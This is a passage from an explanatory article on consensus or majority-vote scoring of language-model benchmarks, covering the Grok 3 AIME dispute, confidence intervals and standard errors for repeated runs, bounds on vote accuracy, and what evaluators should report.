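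OpenAI also reports consensus scores for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with 198 questions. Voting helped much less there, raising o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%. On the 19 biology questions, o1's score fell from 69.2% to 68.4%, a difference of less than one answer.

The same table probably misstates o1-preview's overall GPQA Diamond score under the vote. It lists 78.3%, slightly ahead of o1, although o1 leads by four points on single answers. By subject, o1-preview's vote scores were 89.5% in physics (86 questions), 60.2% in chemistry (93) and 73.7% in biology (19), which average 74.2% when weighted by the number of questions. The same calculation reproduces every other overall GPQA score in the table to within 0.3 points.

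### The dispute over Grok 3

In February 2025, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported 93.3% on the 2025 AIME. It labels this score cons@64 and calls it the company's "highest level of test-time compute". The next sentence gives 84.6% on GPQA without naming a method.

LatestLY reported that an OpenAI employee objected to xAI's chart because it left out the cons@64 score of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Inside Telecom's *xAI’s Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks* describes the same omission. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that the 90.8% for the smaller Grok 3 mini was also a consensus score. Igor Babuschkin of xAI called the allegations "completely wrong", said that xAI had used the same method as OpenAI, and posted a chart for the 2024 exam.

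Babuschkin defended the use of a vote, but the complaint was that the rival's vote score was missing. He had a point, since OpenAI had published 64-answer votes for o1 five months earlier, though OpenAI's table gave both single-answer and vote scores for every model it compared on AIME. The omission could easily matter, because a 64-answer vote raised the scores of DeepSeek's models by 7 to 30 points on the 2024 exam. The 7-billion-parameter model's vote score (83.3%) is higher than R1's single-answer score (79.8%), so a chart comparing those two numbers would rank the small model above the much larger one that produced its training data.

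### Products that sample internally

Some products now run several attempts in parallel before replying. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported in 2025 that Grok 4 with tools scored 38.6% on the exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions. Grok 4 Heavy, which has several agents work on each question, scored 44.4%.

A user of Grok 4 Heavy sends one request and gets one reply, so 44.4% is a fair single-draw score for the product. The score doesn't show that the underlying model is better than Grok 4, and each reply takes more computation than one from Grok 4. An evaluator can count each reply as one draw but should report the computation used alongside the score. If the evaluator then votes over several replies, that vote is added to whatever the product already does to combine its attempts.

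Tables that collect scores from different sources can also obscure how each score was produced. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, a blog post from August 2026, examines xAI's comparison of Grok 4.6 with other models on ten benchmarks. According to a footnote in the comparison, xAI used the best published scores for other companies' models, whether from their developers or from others. This is generous to the competitors, who took seven of the ten top places. But the best published score is also the most likely to come from a vote or extra attempts, and the footnote doesn't identify the method behind each score.

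### Averaging and voting estimate different things

An evaluator with five answers to every question can average their accuracy or score the answer chosen by vote. Averaging estimates the accuracy of a single draw, and each extra run makes that estimate more precise, while voting estimates the accuracy of a system that answers by vote.

Engineers at the job site Indeed demonstrated the difference in July 2026 with a simulated model that sorted items into four categories and was right in 70% of single runs. They tested it on 200 items, calculated a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy, and repeated this 2,000 times. If a method for calculating the interval works, about 95% of its intervals should contain the true figure of 70%.

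They calculated the intervals with the *bootstrap*. From the 200 items, the evaluator draws 200 at random, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all. The evaluator then recalculates the score and repeats the process, in this case 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores is the interval. Indeed's engineers compared several ways of handling the repeated runs:

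| Method | Intervals that contain 70% | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| One run per item | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| Five runs, all kept together with their item | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Five runs, resampled within each item as well | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Five runs, one picked at random each time | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Five runs, reduced to the most common answer | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

Keeping all five runs together works best. The resulting intervals have the right coverage and are less than half as wide as those from a single run. The next two methods produce intervals that are too wide, because they add back run-to-run noise that averaging has already removed.

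In the simulation, a five-run vote is right about 88% of the time, so an interval around its score almost never includes the single-run accuracy of 70%. The interval is still a valid description of a five-vote system. With three runs per item, 6.7% of the vote's intervals contained 70%. With two runs, 95.3% did, but only because a two-run vote with random tie-breaking is exactly as accurate as a single run.

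Indeed recommends matching the calculation to the system people will use. If the deployed system votes, vote accuracy is the right target, and the evaluator may want to run several separate votes per question to measure it well. If the system answers once, the evaluator should average accuracy over the individual answers.

### Uncertainty comes from the questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each, and is always right on 70 of them and always wrong on the other 30. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points. But the repeats added no information, because each one scored the same as the first answer to that question. The evaluator has only 100 independent results, so the standard error is 4.6 points.

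Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against this kind of pooling. The evaluator should first average the runs on each question and then calculate the standard error from those averages. With n questions and K runs per question, it is

SE = √( [V + W/K] / n )

where V is the variance between questions in the model's chance of being right, and W is the average variance between runs on the same question. More runs reduce only the second part. More questions reduce both.

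In Miller's example, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. The first row of the table gives the resulting standard errors for 1,000 questions. The second row applies the same assumptions to one vote per question, with two options:

| Runs per question | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.91 |
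| Standard error of the vote score | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The second row doesn't change because a recorded vote is either right or wrong, just like a single answer. The expected score here is 50% with or without voting, so the standard error stays the same. Averaging nine runs per question narrows the error bar by a third, while voting on them doesn't narrow it at all.

Miller makes a similar argument against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. If the model answers a true-or-false question with a single token, greedy decoding turns a 51% chance of being right into 100% and a 49% chance into zero. In Miller's example, this removes the noise between runs but triples the variance between questions. Greedy decoding can also change the score. If the chance of being right is spread evenly across questions from one third to 100%, single-draw accuracy is 66.7% and greedy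 accuracy is 75%.

The benefit of extra runs varies widely. Indeed's engineers ran small models five times at temperature zero on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They then calculated intervals for the difference between the two prompts. For Qwen 3 8B, where the difference was one point, using five runs instead of one narrowed the interval by 54%. For Gemma 3 12B, where reasoning added 42 points, the extra runs narrowed the interval by 3%, because the difference hardly varied between runs and most of its uncertainty came from the choice of questions.

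These error bars treat the questions as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones. Someone who only wants to know whether the same model would repeat its score on the same questions needs just the run-to-run part, W/K, which approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

To compare two models, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the variation between questions cancels out. Suppose two models have the evenly spread chances described above, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, and the test has 198 questions, as GPQA Diamond does. With one run per question, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12.9 points at the usual 5% significance level. With ten runs, the detectable difference is 6.8 points. (Miller's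 published figures are 13.2 and 7.5 points, but they use a variance of 1/9 where the stated assumptions give 1/12.) Even unlimited runs would only lower it to 5.7 points, so a test of this size often can't settle which of two similar models is better, whatever the evaluator does with the repeated answers.

### What two runs can show about a vote

Before running a vote, an evaluator may want to know whether it would change the score. For two-option questions with known answers, two runs limit how accurate the vote could be. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (May 2026), Liu calculates the highest and lowest vote accuracy that the two runs allow.

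Suppose both runs are right on 60% of the questions, exactly one is right on 20%, and neither is right on 20%. Single-draw accuracy is 60% plus half of 20%, or 70%. Call this μ, and call the share with both runs right ν. If q is the model's chance of being right on a question, ν is the average of q². A three-run vote is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, so the only missing piece is the average of q³, and μ and ν limit how large or small that can be. The resulting limits on three-vote accuracy are

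lowest = ν + 2(μ − ν)² / (1 − μ) = 0.6 + 0.02 / 0.3 = 66.7%

highest = 3ν − 2ν² / μ = 1.8 − 0.72 / 0.7 = 77.1%

With unlimited votes, the range widens to between 50% and 90%. The table gives four benchmarks that would all produce the same 60/20/20 split, at least very nearly:

| Questions in the benchmark | 1 vote | 3 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% with q = 1, 45% with q = 1/3 | 70% | 66.7% | 55% |
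| 82% with q = 6/7, 18% with q = 0 | 70% | 77.1% | 82% |
| 50% with q = 1, 40% just above 0.5, 10% with q = 0 | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| 50% with q = 1, 40% just below 0.5, 10% with q = 0 | 70% | 70% | 50% |

The last two benchmarks are almost identical, and no realistic number of runs would tell them apart. On 40% of the questions, the model is right about half the time, and a tiny difference in that rate determines whether an unlimited vote gets all of them right or all of them wrong.

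Two runs are sometimes enough to show that voting will help. If single-draw accuracy is above one half, three votes are certain to beat one when questions with exactly one right run are more than twice as common as questions with none. This is the same as requiring that, when one run is wrong, the other is right more than half the time. In the example, the other run is right only a third of the time (10% out of 30%), so voting could lower the score. If both runs were right on 60% of questions, one on 28% and neither on 12%, the condition would hold, and three votes would raise the score from 74% to at least 75.1%.

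The runs also give an upper bound on the effect of voting, since three votes can't move the score by more than half the rate at which two runs differ in correctness. At temperature 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B gave one right and one wrong answer on only 51 of 8,192 questions. Allowing for sampling error, Liu concludes that three votes could add at most 0.46 points.

The limits above assume independent runs and exact percentages, but percentages from a small test are uncertain. On 496 mathematics problems, scored by whether most runs were right, the limits on nine-vote accuracy calculated from two runs of Qwen3-14B were as far apart as 85.3% and 96.6%. The actual accuracy was 92.7%. With four options, the lower limit still holds but the upper one doesn't, because a right answer can win with less than half the votes.

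Even a guaranteed gain may not justify voting, because a single answer to a better prompt can score higher. In one test, Phi-4-mini judged whether a sentence answered a question, at temperature 2.0 and with randomly varied prompt wording. Two runs established that voting would gain at least 0.72 points, and a third run on 1,024 of the questions showed a gain of 4.65 points, to 81.2%. On the same 1,024 questions, one answer to a plain, fixed prompt scored 84.3%. The random wording had lowered the accuracy of single answers, and three votes recovered only part of the loss.

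### A ranking that reversed

Liu also found a case in which voting reversed the ranking of two models. The task was QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and each model answered each of 8,192 items five times. To use all five runs, Liu averaged the three-vote result over the ten ways to choose three of them. For example, if three of the five runs are correct, seven of the ten groups have a correct majority, so the item counts as 70% correct for a three-vote system and 60% for a single run.

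| | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini's lead over Llama 3.1-8B | −0.86 points | +0.37 points | +1.04 points |

Taking five votes added 1.98 points to Phi-4-mini's score but only 0.08 to Llama's, because Phi-4-mini ran at temperature 2.0 and Llama at 0.2. Llama nearly always repeated the same answer, while Phi-4-mini's answers varied much more.

This reversal is more between two set-ups than between two models. When both models ran at the same temperature, Phi-4-mini led on single answers by two to five points at all three settings Liu tried. Liu reports no confidence intervals for the differences in the table and found them by searching for reversals. The example still shows that the number of votes and the temperature can change which model scores higher when the two are close. An evaluator should compare models at the number of votes that people will use.

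### What to report

The table lists what readers need to know about a consensus score and gives an example of how much each item can matter. Some examples come from real models and others from the worked examples in earlier sections.

| Item | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Rule | On the same 100 two-option questions, a single draw scores 69.0%, first-to-three 73.3% and lead-by-three 74.5% |
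| Cap on draws | A benchmark that scores 78.9% with five votes can fall to 70% with unlimited votes |
| Temperature | On one yes-or-no task, Llama 3.1-8B scored about 65% after five votes at temperature 0.2 and 63% at 2.0 |
| Ties | Random guessing among four options, with ten draws, scores 25% if ties are broken at random and 33.6% if any tie that includes the right answer counts |
| Fallback | Gemini Ultra scored 85.0% on MMLU with a plain vote and 90.0% with a greedy answer as the fallback |
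| Unreadable answers | Llama 3 8B scored 46.2% on biology questions with unreadable answers counted as wrong, and would score 66.9% with them left out |
| Draws used | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 55.5% on AIME with one draw and 83.3% with 64 |
| Single-draw accuracy | That model and o1 both scored 83.3% with 64 votes, but o1 was 19 points better on single answers |
| Same rule for every model | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with 64 votes beats DeepSeek-R1 with one, but trails it by 24 points when both answer once |

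Counting unreadable answers as wrong could reverse a conclusion in Indeed's tests on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3 8B scored 46.2% on biology when told to reason step by step and 63.6% when told to answer directly, so reasoning seemed to lower its score by 17 points. But 31% of its reasoned responses had no readable answer, compared with 2% of its direct ones. In most of these failures, the model replied that it was ready for the question, although the prompt already contained it. Among readable answers only, reasoning scored slightly higher, at 66.9% compared with 65.0%. The two groups may cover different questions, so this doesn't prove that reasoning helped, but it suggests that formatting explains most of the 17 points. The original MMLU-Pro code would have produced a different score, because it picks a random option when it can't find an answer.

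If a rule stops early, the report should give the average number of draws as well as the cap, and should take single-draw accuracy from the first draw on each question. An evaluator who leaves questions unanswered also has to report coverage. Both the consensus score and the single-draw score need a standard error calculated over questions.

All of this fits in a few lines. For the benchmark of 100 two-option questions, a complete report could read: "Vote accuracy was 73.9% (standard error 4.4 points) and single-draw accuracy was 69.0% (standard error 4.6 points) on 100 questions. We sampled answers at temperature 0.7 until one option had five votes, which took at most nine readable draws and 6.35 on average. We discarded unreadable answers and redrew them. There were no ties or unanswered questions. We used the same procedure for all models."
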